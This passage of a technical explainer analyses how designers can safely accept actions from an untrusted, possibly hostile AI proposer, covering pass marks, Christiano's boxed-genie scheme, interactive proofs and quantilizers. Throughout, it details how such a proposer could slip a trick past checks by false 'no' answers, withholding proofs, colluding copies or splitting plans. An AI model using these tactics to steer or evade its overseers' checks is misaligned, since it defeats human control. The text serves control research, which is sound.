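If the fallback has an expected utility of 0.5 and the best schedule the proposer can find averages 0.9, then E[M] is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Setting T to half of that, 0.2, means accepting only schedules proved to reach 0.7. The result then guarantees an average of at least 0.7, while the plain target theorem guarantees only 0.5. The candidates include only actions the proposer can find a proof for, so the benchmark is the best of those, which may be worse than the best action overall.

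### Why a pass mark secures half

Assume that the candidates' values are independent, and set T = E[M]/2. Let p be the probability that at least one candidate reaches T. When one does, the designers get at least T, so these cases contribute at least pT to their average.

They also get any surplus above T. If candidate i is the only one that passes, the proposer has to submit it, and the surplus is xᵢ − T. The chance that no other candidate passes is at least 1 − p, and by independence it does not depend on xᵢ. The expected surplus is therefore at least 1 − p times the sum of all the candidates' average surpluses, counting a candidate below T as zero. That sum is at least E[M] − T, because the best candidate's surplus is one of the terms. Altogether,

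expected value ≥ pT + (1 − p)(E[M] − T) = pT + (1 − p)T = T

If at least one candidate usually passes, the designers usually get at least T. If it is rare for any candidate to pass, two hardly ever pass together, so the proposer hardly ever has a choice. The proof doesn't use the proposer's values yᵢ, so it covers even a proposer that sees every candidate and always submits the one that passes and is worst for the designers.

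Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved this inequality in the 1970s for a different problem. A gambler sees a series of random prizes one at a time and must take or leave each, while a prophet sees them all in advance and takes the largest. The gambler can expect at least half as much as the prophet, a result known as the prophet inequality. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) gives a short proof in which the gambler takes the first prize above a threshold of half the expected maximum. Kleinberg and Kleinberg connect the two problems by lining up the candidates in order of the proposer's preference, favourite first. The proposer submits the first candidate that passes, just as the gambler takes the first prize above the threshold.

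No acceptance rule can guarantee more than half of E[M], the expected value of the best candidate, in general. Suppose the proposer examines 1,000 candidates. Nearly all are worth 1, but each has a one in 100,000 chance of being worth 100. At least one of these rare candidates turns up about 1% of the time, so E[M] is about 2. Suppose also that the proposer prefers the ordinary candidates. If the designers accept those, they get 1. If they accept only the rare ones, they get 100 about 1% of the time, which averages about 1.

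The guarantee is better when the proposer has its own interests but isn't hostile to the designers. If its values are independent of theirs and both come from continuous distributions, a pass mark can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, or about 63%. If the designers can also see how much the proposer likes each proposal, they can set a higher pass mark for the ones it likes more, which raises the guarantee to about 74.5% when there are many candidates. A hostile proposer's values aren't independent of the designers', because it likes a candidate more the less they do.

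### A hostile choice between two candidates

Suppose there are two candidates, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The larger averages 2/3, so the pass mark is 1/3. Both candidates fail with a probability of 1/9, and the designers get nothing. Exactly one passes with a probability of 4/9, and it is worth 2/3 on average. Both pass with a probability of 4/9, and then the smaller averages 5/9 and the larger 7/9. A hostile proposer submits the smaller, which gives

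4/9 × 2/3 + 4/9 × 5/9 = 44/81 ≈ 0.54

| Who chooses | Pass mark | Expected value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| The designers, seeing both candidates | None | 54/81 ≈ 0.67 |
| A proposer that shares their goal | 1/3 | 52/81 ≈ 0.64 |
| A neutral selector | 1/3 | 48/81 ≈ 0.59 |
| A hostile proposer | 1/3 | 44/81 ≈ 0.54 |
| A hostile proposer | None | 27/81 ≈ 0.33 |

The pass mark lowers the expected value by 2/81 because it rejects pairs in which both candidates are poor, and the hostile choice lowers it by another 8/81. Half the expected maximum is a convenient mark, but a mark of √2 − 1, or about 0.41, does better against a hostile proposer, with an expected value of 0.55.

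The difference becomes much larger when the proposer searches more widely. With 1,000 uniform candidates, the best averages 0.999. A mark at half that average lets about 500 candidates pass, and a hostile proposer submits one worth about 0.50. With a mark of 0.993, at least one candidate passes 99.9% of the time, and every candidate that passes is worth at least 0.993. If the designers know the distribution well enough to set this mark, they average more than 0.99, and the proposer's choice lowers their average by less than 1%.

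### Which proposals to forbid

Setting a high standard for approval means rejecting some good proposals. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study which ones a principal should reject when it can verify the chosen project but does not know what else was available. Their 2008 working paper with the same title had set out much of the analysis, starting from merger policy.

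Suppose one merger would add 5 to a firm's profit and cost consumers 1, while another would add 3 to profit and benefit consumers by 3. A regulator who cares about the total prefers the second, which has a total of 6 rather than 4. If the regulator permits every merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the first. If the regulator instead blocks any merger that harms consumers, the firm proposes the second, which gives the higher total. But if only the first merger is available, this rule blocks it and loses a gain of 4.

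Armstrong and Vickers find that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule forbids some that are good for the principal. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely beneficial, and doing so may push the agent towards a much better one. The best rule is also stricter for projects the agent likes more, because the agent would choose them over more alternatives.

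In one worked example, the agent's payoff u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the principal's payoff is independently uniform between −1 and 1. The number of available projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean µ, and the principal cares only about its own payoff. The best rule is to accept a project if the principal's payoff is at least µu/(4 + µu).

| Average number of projects | Required payoff when u = 0.5 | Required payoff when u = 1 |
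|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A stronger proposer, with more projects to choose from, therefore calls for a stricter rule. This depends on the check being right, since a stricter mark can make outcomes worse when the score is wrong in extreme cases. It also depends on knowing u, and designers may have little idea what an untrusted proposer wants. In that case, a mark based only on the designers' own value is more practical.

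The principal must also keep to the rule. If the agent reports that it has no permitted project, the principal is tempted to allow a good project that the rule forbids. A proof checker applies its pass mark mechanically, but the people who set the mark can lower it. If they do so after a run of error values, the proposer can gain by withholding proofs.

### How the conditions can fail

Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the designers can see a proposal's true value. A specification gap breaks this assumption, as the discussion of Goodhart's law showed. If the designers couldn't check the value at all, they could only permit or forbid actions in advance. In their reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) report that competing with the benchmark is hopeless in this case.

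The designers also need to know something about the distribution. According to Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, the expected maximum is enough for the guarantee of half. But this is the average value of the best action the proposer can find, which is hard to estimate for a proposer stronger than any the designers have used before. For a mark T that may be wrong, the proof above still gives

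expected value ≥ the smaller of T and E[M] − T

If the designers set the mark 20% too high or too low, the guarantee falls from 50% of the benchmark to 40%. If they set it twice as high as they should, the guarantee disappears, because every candidate might fall just short. Underestimating a strong proposer weakens the guarantee without eliminating it. If the proposer can find improvements of 0.4 but the designers expect only 0.1, they set the mark at 0.05, and a hostile proposer doesn't have to give them much more than that. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single proposer, no rule that ignores the distribution can guarantee any fixed share of the benchmark. They also describe algorithms that learn a rule over repeated rounds, and rules for several competing proposers that don't need the distribution in some settings. The benefit of competition would presumably vanish if the proposers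 colluded.

Actions such as valve schedules share most of their features, so treating candidates as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose ten schedules are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. The proposer always finds the first, and each time it finds one it has an even chance of finding the next. The best schedule it finds is worth 11 on average. A hostile proposer submits the least valuable schedule that the designers permit. If that schedule is worth 16, the proposer finds it one time in eight, so the designers get 2 on average. They get the same average whichever schedules they permit. With 100 such schedules instead of ten, the best one found would be worth 101 on average, and the designers would still get 2.

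The bound also assumes that the proposer wants something accepted. In the model, the proposer gets zero if its candidate is rejected and at least zero if it is accepted, so it never gains by withholding a candidate. A proposer that prefers the fallback can return an error every time, leaving the designers with no improvement. The 44/81 figure applies only to a hostile proposer that must submit a passing candidate when it has one.

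Finally, everything the designers accept must be worth at least zero. The target theorem ensures this only on average. Armstrong and Vickers find that when the agent pays for its own search, the principal may do best to permit some projects that harm it, so that the agent keeps looking. The fallback also doesn't stay fixed at zero over a series of decisions, since one day's schedule can leave only poor options for the next. An expected utility that counts the later days would include this loss.

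### Adding a limit on cost to a safety check

Many practical checkers test only whether an action is safe, which leaves the proposer free to waste money. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, add a limit on cost. In their system, a trusted program simulates each proposed step and checks it against hard constraints, such as the limits of a battery, without using formal proofs. A trusted but slow solver serves as the fallback.

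An untrusted source, which can be a language model, drafts the next K steps. The checker cuts the draft before the first unsafe step. The system then looks for the longest remaining opening part of the draft that satisfies

cost of these steps + estimated cost afterwards ≤ (1 + τ) × estimated cost from now

where τ is a small tolerance. If no part of the draft qualifies, the solver chooses one step instead.

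Suppose the estimated cost from now is 100 and τ is 4%, so the limit is 104. The first step costs 5 and leaves an estimated 96, for a total of 101. Two steps cost 11 and leave 92, for a total of 103. Three cost 19 and leave 89, for a total of 108, and a fourth would raise the total further. The system therefore carries out two steps and asks for a new draft.

This is in effect a target theorem with some slack, since it compares the proposal with what the fallback would achieve. The fallback here is already good, unlike "do nothing". The untrusted source mainly saves time, because each accepted step spares the solver a calculation.

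Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a simulated household battery, using a simple forecast to supply the drafts. None of the versions in the table broke a constraint.

| Acceptance rule | Extra cost compared with the solver | Reduction in solver calls |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe draft | 44.5% | 100% |
| Safety check and cost limit | 0.63% | 60.4% |
| The same, with a margin for errors in the estimates | 0.02% | 37.2% |

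The researchers also tried six language models as sources. One, Gemma-4-12B, broke constraints in 98% of runs when the researchers carried out its plans directly, but never when its plans went through the check. On a harder problem, deciding which power-station generators to run, drafts from Qwen3-8B made the system 2.96 times as fast on average as using the solver at every step, at 2.1% extra cost.

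Deliberate attacks tested more directly how much choice the check leaves the proposer. The researchers trained a network to propose battery plans that were safe but expensive. Without the cost limit, its plans cost 57% more than the solver's, and with the limit they cost 1.4% more. On the generator problem, an attacker with no limit on how much it tried to waste used up the nominal cost budget but broke no constraint. The safety check is exact, but the cost limit relies on estimates of future cost, and a strong searcher can look for states where those estimates are wrong.

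The tolerance also applies separately to each accepted part of a plan. Suppose the tolerance is 4% and a day's remaining cost falls steadily from 100 to zero over 24 steps. If the plan is accepted in six parts of four steps each, the proposer can add as much as 14 to the cost. If the proposer makes every draft fail after its first step, there are 24 accepted parts, and it can add as much as 50. A single allowance for the whole day would remove the advantage of splitting the plan.

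## Schemes that leave the proposer no choice

A pass mark limits how much the designers can lose through the proposer's choice, but the proposer can still choose among the answers that pass. A more ambitious idea is to let only one answer pass, which leaves the proposer no choice. Paul Christiano proposed a way of doing this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* in December 2010 and withdrew it about two years later.

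### Christiano's search by yes-or-no questions

In the post, the owner of a hostile genie can destroy it or release it into another world, where it can no longer affect humans. The genie wants release more than anything, and the owner can conjure new genies at will.

The owner could release the genie if it delivers a valid proof of some theorem and destroy it otherwise, but the genie would still choose which valid proof the owner reads.

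Christiano therefore has the filter report only whether the genie supplied a valid proof, and the report always comes after exactly ten minutes. The genie can't fake a "yes", but it can cause a "no" by withholding a proof.

The owner can still recover a whole proof by asking many questions, with a new genie for each. The owner first asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length starting with 0, and extends the known part one bit at a time. If every genie is honest, the result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs they can find.

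Suppose the genies can find exactly three four-bit proofs, 1001, 1011 and 1110, and no shorter ones. The right-hand column shows what happens if the sixth genie withholds its proof.

| Question | All genies honest | Sixth genie withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Length 1, 2 or 3? No each time | The same |
| 4 | Length 4? Yes | The same |
| 5 | Starts with 0? No | The same |
| 6 | Starts with 10? Yes | Starts with 10? No (false) |
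| 7 | Starts with 100? Yes | Starts with 110? No |
| 8 | Is it 1000? No | Is it 1110? Yes |
| Result | 1001 | 1110 |

In the honest run, the owner learns from question 7 that some proof starts with 100, and from question 8 that it isn't 1000, so it must be 1001. Finding the four bits takes eight questions, one per bit while finding the length and one per bit while fixing the bit's value.

The result is the shortest proof the genies can find, which may not be the shortest that exists. A commenter suggested asking one genie for a proof and a second proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano replied that a genie clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis probably couldn't prove that it had found the shortest proof. Another commenter pointed out that checking every shorter string would in principle determine whether a shorter proof exists, but becomes impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ strings.

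### Random constraints and the 80-question version

At two questions per bit, a proof a trillion bits long requires two trillion questions, which would take about 38 million years at ten minutes each. Christiano estimated that a faster method would need about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

The method first finds the length by repeated halving. The owner asks for a proof of at most 500 billion bits, then 250 billion or 750 billion depending on the answer, and so on. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, 40 questions are enough.

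Many proofs may have that length, so the owner adds random constraints that each rule out about half of all strings. A constraint might require the bits in randomly chosen positions to add up to an odd number. If 1,024 proofs exist, one constraint leaves about 512, two leave about 256, and ten leave about one. Which proof remains depends on the owner's coin tosses, not on the genies. In the four-bit example, requiring the first and third bits to have an odd sum leaves only 1001, while requiring the third and fourth to have an even sum leaves only 1011.

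The owner doesn't know how many proofs there are, so doesn't know how many constraints to add. There are at most 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so about n constraints are always enough, and the owner can find the right number by repeated halving, with another 40 questions. The owner then asks one last genie for the proof itself and lets the whole message through. This is safe only if the genie can think of just one message that satisfies every constraint.

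Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published the underlying idea in 1986. For a formula with n variables, they add random constraints one at a time, producing a series of stricter formulas. If the original has any solution, there is at least a one in four chance that some formula in the series has exactly one solution. Repeating the process with fresh constraints makes failure as unlikely as anyone wants. The drawback is that the owner gets a roughly random proof of the chosen length instead of the alphabetically first one.

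### What the genies have to want

Both versions depend on every genie supplying a proof whenever it can. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, asked why the owner needed an elaborate scheme if the genies were already motivated to be honest. Christiano answered that punishing lies normally requires detecting them. In his scheme, the owner doesn't need to detect lies, because the owner destroys every genie that fails to produce a proof, including those that had no proof to find. A genie that can find a proof is released for handing it over.

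In the right-hand column of the table, however, a single false "no" changes the result from 1001 to 1110. If 1110 is the proof with a trick in it, one genie's sacrifice has delivered the trick to the owner, who cannot detect the false "no". If all the genies coordinate, they can deliver any valid proof they like by answering "yes" only when that proof fits the question, which leaves the owner no better protected than if a single genie had picked the proof.

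The faster version has the same weakness. Suppose 1,024 proofs exist, but the genies pretend to find none once there are five or more constraints. The owner stops at four, which leaves about 64 proofs. The last genie can choose among them, which gives it six bits of control over a message the owner will read.

Keeping the genies apart may not stop them from coordinating. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that they could do so without any contact, by predicting one another and settling on an obvious common plan. The commenter jsteinhardt described a plan in which every genie aims for the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message and withholds anything else. Another commenter suggested that genies with different goals could agree on a message that leads people to build an AI serving a compromise between those goals.

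Christiano replied that no genie would sacrifice itself, because others could offer it nothing worth more than its release. The strength of that reply depends on when the genies decide. In the table, three of the eight genies go free if all are honest, and two if the sixth withholds. Let R be the value of release to each genie, and B the value of getting the harmful proof out. Once the sixth genie has heard its question, it loses R and gains B by withholding, so it withholds only if B is greater than R. But a genie that commits before knowing which question it will face lowers its chance of release only from 3/8 to 2/8, so it gains from the plan whenever B is greater than R/8.

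*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises the question of whether such early commitments bind an agent that later turns out to lose by them. In its example, an agent that wants paperclips has been given control of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. That universe could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before learning the digit, both agents would have gained from agreeing that whichever got control would hand it to the other, since each would then have had an even chance of 10²⁰ of the objects it wants instead of 10¹⁰. The staples agent now asks the paperclip agent to honour that deal. Wei Dai asked Christiano whether his genies might similarly commit to cooperating before any of them had found a proof.

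A genie that ranks its own release above any amount of anything else would refuse even the early deal. Christiano had stipulated roughly this preference, and suggested building an AI that cares only about whether someone presses its reward button before its punishment button. But he later accepted that nobody could prove how such an AI would behave. It might decline a reward because it suspects that it is a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI holds back. He told Wei Dai that the scheme doesn't work, and added a note to the post saying that it "doesn't work at all".

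Parts of the scheme survive the retraction. If the filter is sound, a "yes" still proves that a valid proof exists, and a one-bit answer at a fixed time is still a small channel. Christiano also thought that his preceding post, on building the box itself, had held up well. The search procedure works as intended for a program that always tries its best, such as an ordinary solver without goals of its own, but the scheme can't force a hostile proposer to behave that way.

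### Making the proposer prove a "no"

The false "no" works because the filter doesn't require evidence for a "no". For many problems, such evidence is much longer than the evidence for a "yes". Anyone given a solution to a logical formula can confirm it by trying it. But in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) explain that a short, checkable certificate that no solution exists is very unlikely to be available in general. Existing solvers have produced certificates of hundreds of terabytes.

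In an interactive proof, the checker asks the proposer a series of random questions instead of receiving a certificate, and a false claim leads to a contradiction with high probability. A 2022 proposal would use such proofs to control a boxed AI. It distinguishes an NP-oracle, which can prove only "yes" answers with short certificates, from an IP-oracle, which can also prove "no" answers interactively. In principle, an IP-oracle covers every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

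To see how the questioning works, suppose the proposer claims that the formula "x or y" has no solutions. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all four settings of x and y is the number of solutions. The proposer is claiming that this sum is 0, but it is 3.

The checker first asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct answer is x + 1, which gives 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, for a total of 3. To support its false claim that the total is 0, the proposer must send a different formula whose two values add up to 0, such as 2x − 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at x = 2. The checker then picks a random value r for x from about a billion possibilities, using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime. Unless r is 2, the proposer is committed to a false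 value for the sum over y when x = r.

The checker then asks for the remaining expression as a formula in y, picks a random value s for y, and computes r + s − rs itself. A false answer almost certainly fails to match this value, and the proposer's overall chance of getting a false claim accepted is at most about two in a billion. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings but needs only 100 such rounds.

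With this tool, the designers can ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions and require a proof that no other solution comes before it. The proposer can then only supply that solution or fail to answer.

#### What this costs the proposer

The classic protocols make the proposer go through every setting of the variables, which is impractical for large formulas. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work by building the protocol around an established solving method. Certification adds work only in proportion to the solving time, the checker's time is negligible, and the chance of error in the experiments was at most 10⁻¹⁰. But the fastest modern solvers for ordinary logical formulas don't use that method. The 2024 system of Czerner, Esparza and colleagues covers a procedure from the 1960s that is several orders of magnitude slower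 than modern ones.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to current practice by questioning two provers. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. The protocol works only if the provers cannot exchange information, or if one of them answers each question independently of earlier ones. A checker can't confirm either condition, so Czerner and colleagues advise against such protocols where security matters. Their warning applies to a hostile proposer, since coordination between separate copies also defeats Christiano's scheme.

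When the answer sought is a mathematical proof, an interactive proof must also establish that no shorter one exists, whereas Christiano asked only for the shortest proof his genies could find. A proposer may be able to find a trillion-bit proof without being able to rule out every shorter string, so this requirement excludes most of the searches for which people would want a powerful proposer.

The proposer can also refuse to answer. The designers no longer mistake a refusal for a "no", but they still can't tell whether the proposer was unable or unwilling to answer. By choosing which questions to refuse, it can influence what they ask next and steer them towards a plan. The 2022 proposal calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests replacing AIs that seem to be holding back, or deciding in advance how to choose questions, which would be a severe handicap in an unfamiliar project.

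### The same answer on every run

A pseudo-deterministic algorithm uses random numbers but almost always gives the same answer, called the canonical answer, to the same input. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) extended this idea to an untrusted prover in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*. The prover can make the checker output the canonical answer or reject, but can almost never make it output another answer.

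Researchers have found that, for some problems, a few rounds of questions are enough for a scheme that leaves the prover no choice. One such problem is matching up the points of two networks that have the same structure. For the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, which include solving logical formulas, a scheme with a fixed number of rounds would contradict a widely held belief in complexity theory. A longer exchange would work, but it needs a far more powerful prover.

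Canonical answers take much less computation for some everyday problems. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) gives a method for linear programming, which is maximising a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. Suppose the water tank can release at most 10 units of water a day, x in the morning and y in the afternoon, and the designers want to maximise x + y. Every split of the 10 units is equally good, so the proposer can choose among them. If the designers maximise 1.01x + y instead, the only best answer is to release all 10 in the morning. The checker can confirm this without searching, because 1.01x + y is never more than 1.01(x + y), which is at most 10.1.

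For a problem with d variables and constraints, checking such an answer takes about d² steps, while the best known method for finding it takes about d to the power 2.37. With 10,000 variables, checking takes roughly 30 times fewer steps, leaving aside constant factors. Goemans and colleagues suggest a use in cryptography, where a central authority picks numbers that everyone relies on. If it must prove that its choice is canonical, it can't pick numbers with a secret weakness. For several other problems, their method requires an efficient proof that no earlier solution exists, so it covers only problems for which someone has found such a proof.

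In the tank example, demanding the highest score also brings back full optimisation pressure on any error in the formula.

Requiring a canonical answer can add very little computation or a great deal, even without an untrusted prover. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (Agarwala and Varma, 2025) studies how to cut a network in two by removing connections with the smallest total weight. The method adds tie-breaking weights that are too small to make a worse cut beat a better one, so only one minimum cut remains. For a network of a million points, this multiplies the running time by about 90, ignoring constant factors.

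Aaronson, Gur and Li discuss a much less favourable case in *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026). The task is to name the position of any 1 in a list of N bits, at least half of which are 1. Looking at random positions takes at most two tries on average. Naming the same position on every run takes on the order of √N looks, even with a quantum computer, or about a million for a list of a trillion bits. But they also find efficient canonical versions of several other searches, such as finding a triangle in a network.

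Sometimes only a partial method is known. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, give an efficient algorithm that outputs the same n-bit prime on nearly every run, but their proof that it works covers only infinitely many values of n, not all.

These algorithms don't restrain a hostile proposer by themselves, because it can claim to have run one and return something else. If the designers run the algorithm on their own computer, they don't need the proposer for that task.

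### Questions with only one valid answer

In his comment, jsteinhardt suggested avoiding the problem by asking only questions with unique answers. The prime factors of a large number are an example. Every number has only one set of prime factors, apart from their order, and multiplying them together and testing that each is prime confirms the answer. The checker can remove the choice of order by sorting the factors from smallest to largest before anyone sees them.

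A scheme that allows only one answer takes little computation to run, since the proposer doesn't have to prove that other answers fail. But the designers must know beforehand that only one answer is possible. Mathematicians have proved this for prime factorization. For most other questions, the designers would need a separate proof that no other answer exists.

Allowing only questions with one acceptable answer also rules out most design work. Many programs can sort a list, many valve schedules can keep a tank from overflowing, and any provable theorem has infinitely many proofs. Adding requirements until one answer remains would force the designers to do much of that work themselves or leave it to an arbitrary rule. The proposer can still refuse to answer, so it can send up to 20 bits over 20 separate questions by choosing which ones to answer.

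### A canonical answer can lie in the specification gap

A canonical answer can still be a bad one, even though the proposer didn't choose it. Christiano acknowledged in the original post that if almost all cancer cures that met the formal requirements also wiped out humanity, his procedure would probably return one that did.

Choosing the shortest valid program as the canonical answer can favour a useless one, even without a hostile proposer. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets *claimcheck*'s faulty sorting specification and is shorter than any program that really sorts. Leaving out a requirement often allows a shorter solution, so a preference for short answers can favour programs that violate the missing requirement. Random constraints don't remove this bias if the designers first search for the shortest length, as in Christiano's faster version.

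Alphabetical order also causes problems. Suppose the tank's designers write each daily schedule as 20 digits, with 0 for a shut valve and 1 for an open one. The first schedule in the accepted set is then 20 zeros, which is the fallback, so the agent would never do anything else. If the designers exclude the fallback, the rule favours schedules that keep the valve shut for as much of the morning as possible, whether or not that is wise.

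They could instead shuffle the schedules once and always take the first accepted one in the shuffled order. The chance of picking a harmful schedule is then one in 512, as with any uniform draw. But if that happens, the agent damages the pipe every day that it faces the same observation and the same accepted set. Reshuffling each day would prevent the repetition, and would amount to drawing a schedule at random.

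## Drawing at random from what passes

If designers would accept any action that passes the checker, they can choose one at random instead of letting the proposer choose. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied a similar kind of agent in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her main result is a limit on the agent's expected harm that holds even when nobody knows which actions are harmful, and it also applies when actions must pass a proof checker.

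### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer then ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

Suppose the engineer who used to run the water tank left records of 1,000 daily schedules. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of the 100 highest-scoring schedules at random. With q = 1 it would imitate the engineer, and with q = 0.001 it would always pick the engineer's highest-scoring schedule.

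If one of the 1,000 schedules damages the pipe, the engineer's rate of damage is 0.1%. In the worst case that schedule is among the top 100, and the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time, ten times as often. The general proof is just as short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Q(a) is D(a)/q for actions in the top fraction and zero for the rest, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and h is never negative, then

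expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) h(a) / q = (expected harm under D) / q

The designers don't need to know h. Drawing from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100.

The proof fails if h can be negative, that is, if some actions are better than their scores. Suppose half of the engineer's schedules are 100 units worse than they score, and the other half are 100 units better. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might draw only from the worse half. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if scores can be too low by any amount as well as too high, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If scores can be too low only by a limited amount, quantilizers give the best possible guarantee. A strategy that sometimes takes actions outside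 the base distribution has no guarantee, because those actions don't affect the average harm under D.

### The same bound for a proof checker

A trusted program could draw schedules from a base distribution until one passes the checker. Let P be the probability that a single draw passes. The agent then takes each passing action with probability D(a)/P, so the same proof gives

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under D) / P

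In the water-tank example, suppose the base distribution is uniform over all 2²⁰ schedules and ten of them damage the pipe, including the eight that pass the checker. Since 4,096 schedules pass, P is 1/256. The bound on the daily risk is 10/4,096, or 0.24%, and the true risk is 8/4,096, or 0.20%. The bound is slightly high because it counts the two harmful schedules that the checker rejects.

A checker fixes the pass mark, so P depends on how demanding that mark is, whereas a quantilizer fixes the fraction q and the pass mark follows from it. Designers can estimate P by counting how many draws the program needs, which averages 256 here.

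This calculation assumes that somebody finds a proof for every drawn schedule that has one. The designers can ask the proposer for these proofs. The proposer then can't suggest a schedule of its own, but it can withhold proofs. If it proves the target theorem only for the eight harmful schedules, and the program keeps drawing until one passes, the agent damages the pipe every time. The program would need about 131,000 draws to reach one of them.

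A limit on the number of draws prevents most of this damage. If the program stops after R draws and the agent uses its fallback, a harmful schedule can run only if it was one of the R draws. If the fallback is harmless, the expected harm is at most R times the base level, whatever the proposer withholds. With R = 1,000, at least one schedule that could pass comes up on 98% of days. A hostile proposer then has at most a 0.76% chance of damaging the pipe each day. That is about four times the risk with an honest proposer, but far below the 100% a hostile one could achieve by choosing the schedule itself.

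The limit also leaves the proposer less choice. About four of the 1,000 draws have a proof, so the proposer can choose among roughly four schedules and the fallback. That gives it about 2.3 bits a day instead of 12.

### Where the protection runs out

#### Passing actions may be too rare

Random drawing works for the tank because one schedule in 256 passes. Useful proposals are usually much rarer. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters from a 32-character alphabet, and hardly any are programs that do a given job. To find one, designers need a strong search, which means relying on the untrusted proposer again. The checker can't confirm that the proposer picked its program at random from those that pass.

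A stricter pass mark also makes passing rarer, as in the earlier example where harmful schedules score highly.

| Pass mark | Schedules that pass | Average number of draws | Bound on daily risk | True daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,096 | 256 | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 43,691 | 42% | 33% |

*Embedded Agency* describes this danger for quantilizers. As designers turn up a setting, performance seems to improve, but the risk also rises until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

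#### The base distribution must be safe

A uniform distribution over schedules is easy to sample, but it doesn't tend to avoid harm. Suppose the schedules the engineer would normally write would damage the pipe one day in a million, and one in ten of them passes. Drawing from these schedules until one passes gives a daily risk of at most one in 100,000, or less than 0.4% over a year. A trusted distribution like this both lowers the base level of harm and raises P.

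*when to use quantilization* argues for trusting human behaviour on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the instructions but shouldn't often commit them while demonstrating the task. This is plausible for familiar work, though *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error.

#### Repeated draws add up

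If each day's damage depends only on that day's schedule, the daily bounds add. In the uniform example, the expected number of damaging days is at most 0.89 a year. If the damage needs a particular combination of days, the factors multiply, as they do for a proposer's choices. Over five days, their product is 256⁵, about a trillion. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

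If the harm depends on the states the tank passes through rather than on whole sequences, designers can avoid such enormous factors by comparing how often each state occurs under the new policy and under the trusted one. If the engineer lets the tank get more than 95% full on one day in 1,000, and the new policy does so on one day in 100, the harm from that state rises tenfold. For an environment with finitely many states and known rules, a computer can efficiently find the policy that best balances its score against the largest such factor. But if the rules leave out the pipe, the comparison will not include the state that matters.

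#### The agent may not stay a quantilizer

MIRI suggests that quantilizers can avoid Armstrong's problem of satisficers turning into maximisers. If humans would hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer based on human behaviour will hardly ever do so either. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. Writing a program that maximises can be ordinary work for an engineer.

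### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a related safeguard. They train a model to earn a high score, but penalise it for moving away from a base policy, usually an earlier model that only predicts text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, it is the average of

ln(π(a) / β(a))

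over actions a drawn from π, measured in nats. A quantilizer limits this ratio for every action, whereas a KL limit restricts only the average of its logarithm. Something that the base policy does once in 22,000 times can become certain at a cost of 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Drawing until something passes has a divergence of exactly ln(1/P), or 5.5 nats a day for the tank.

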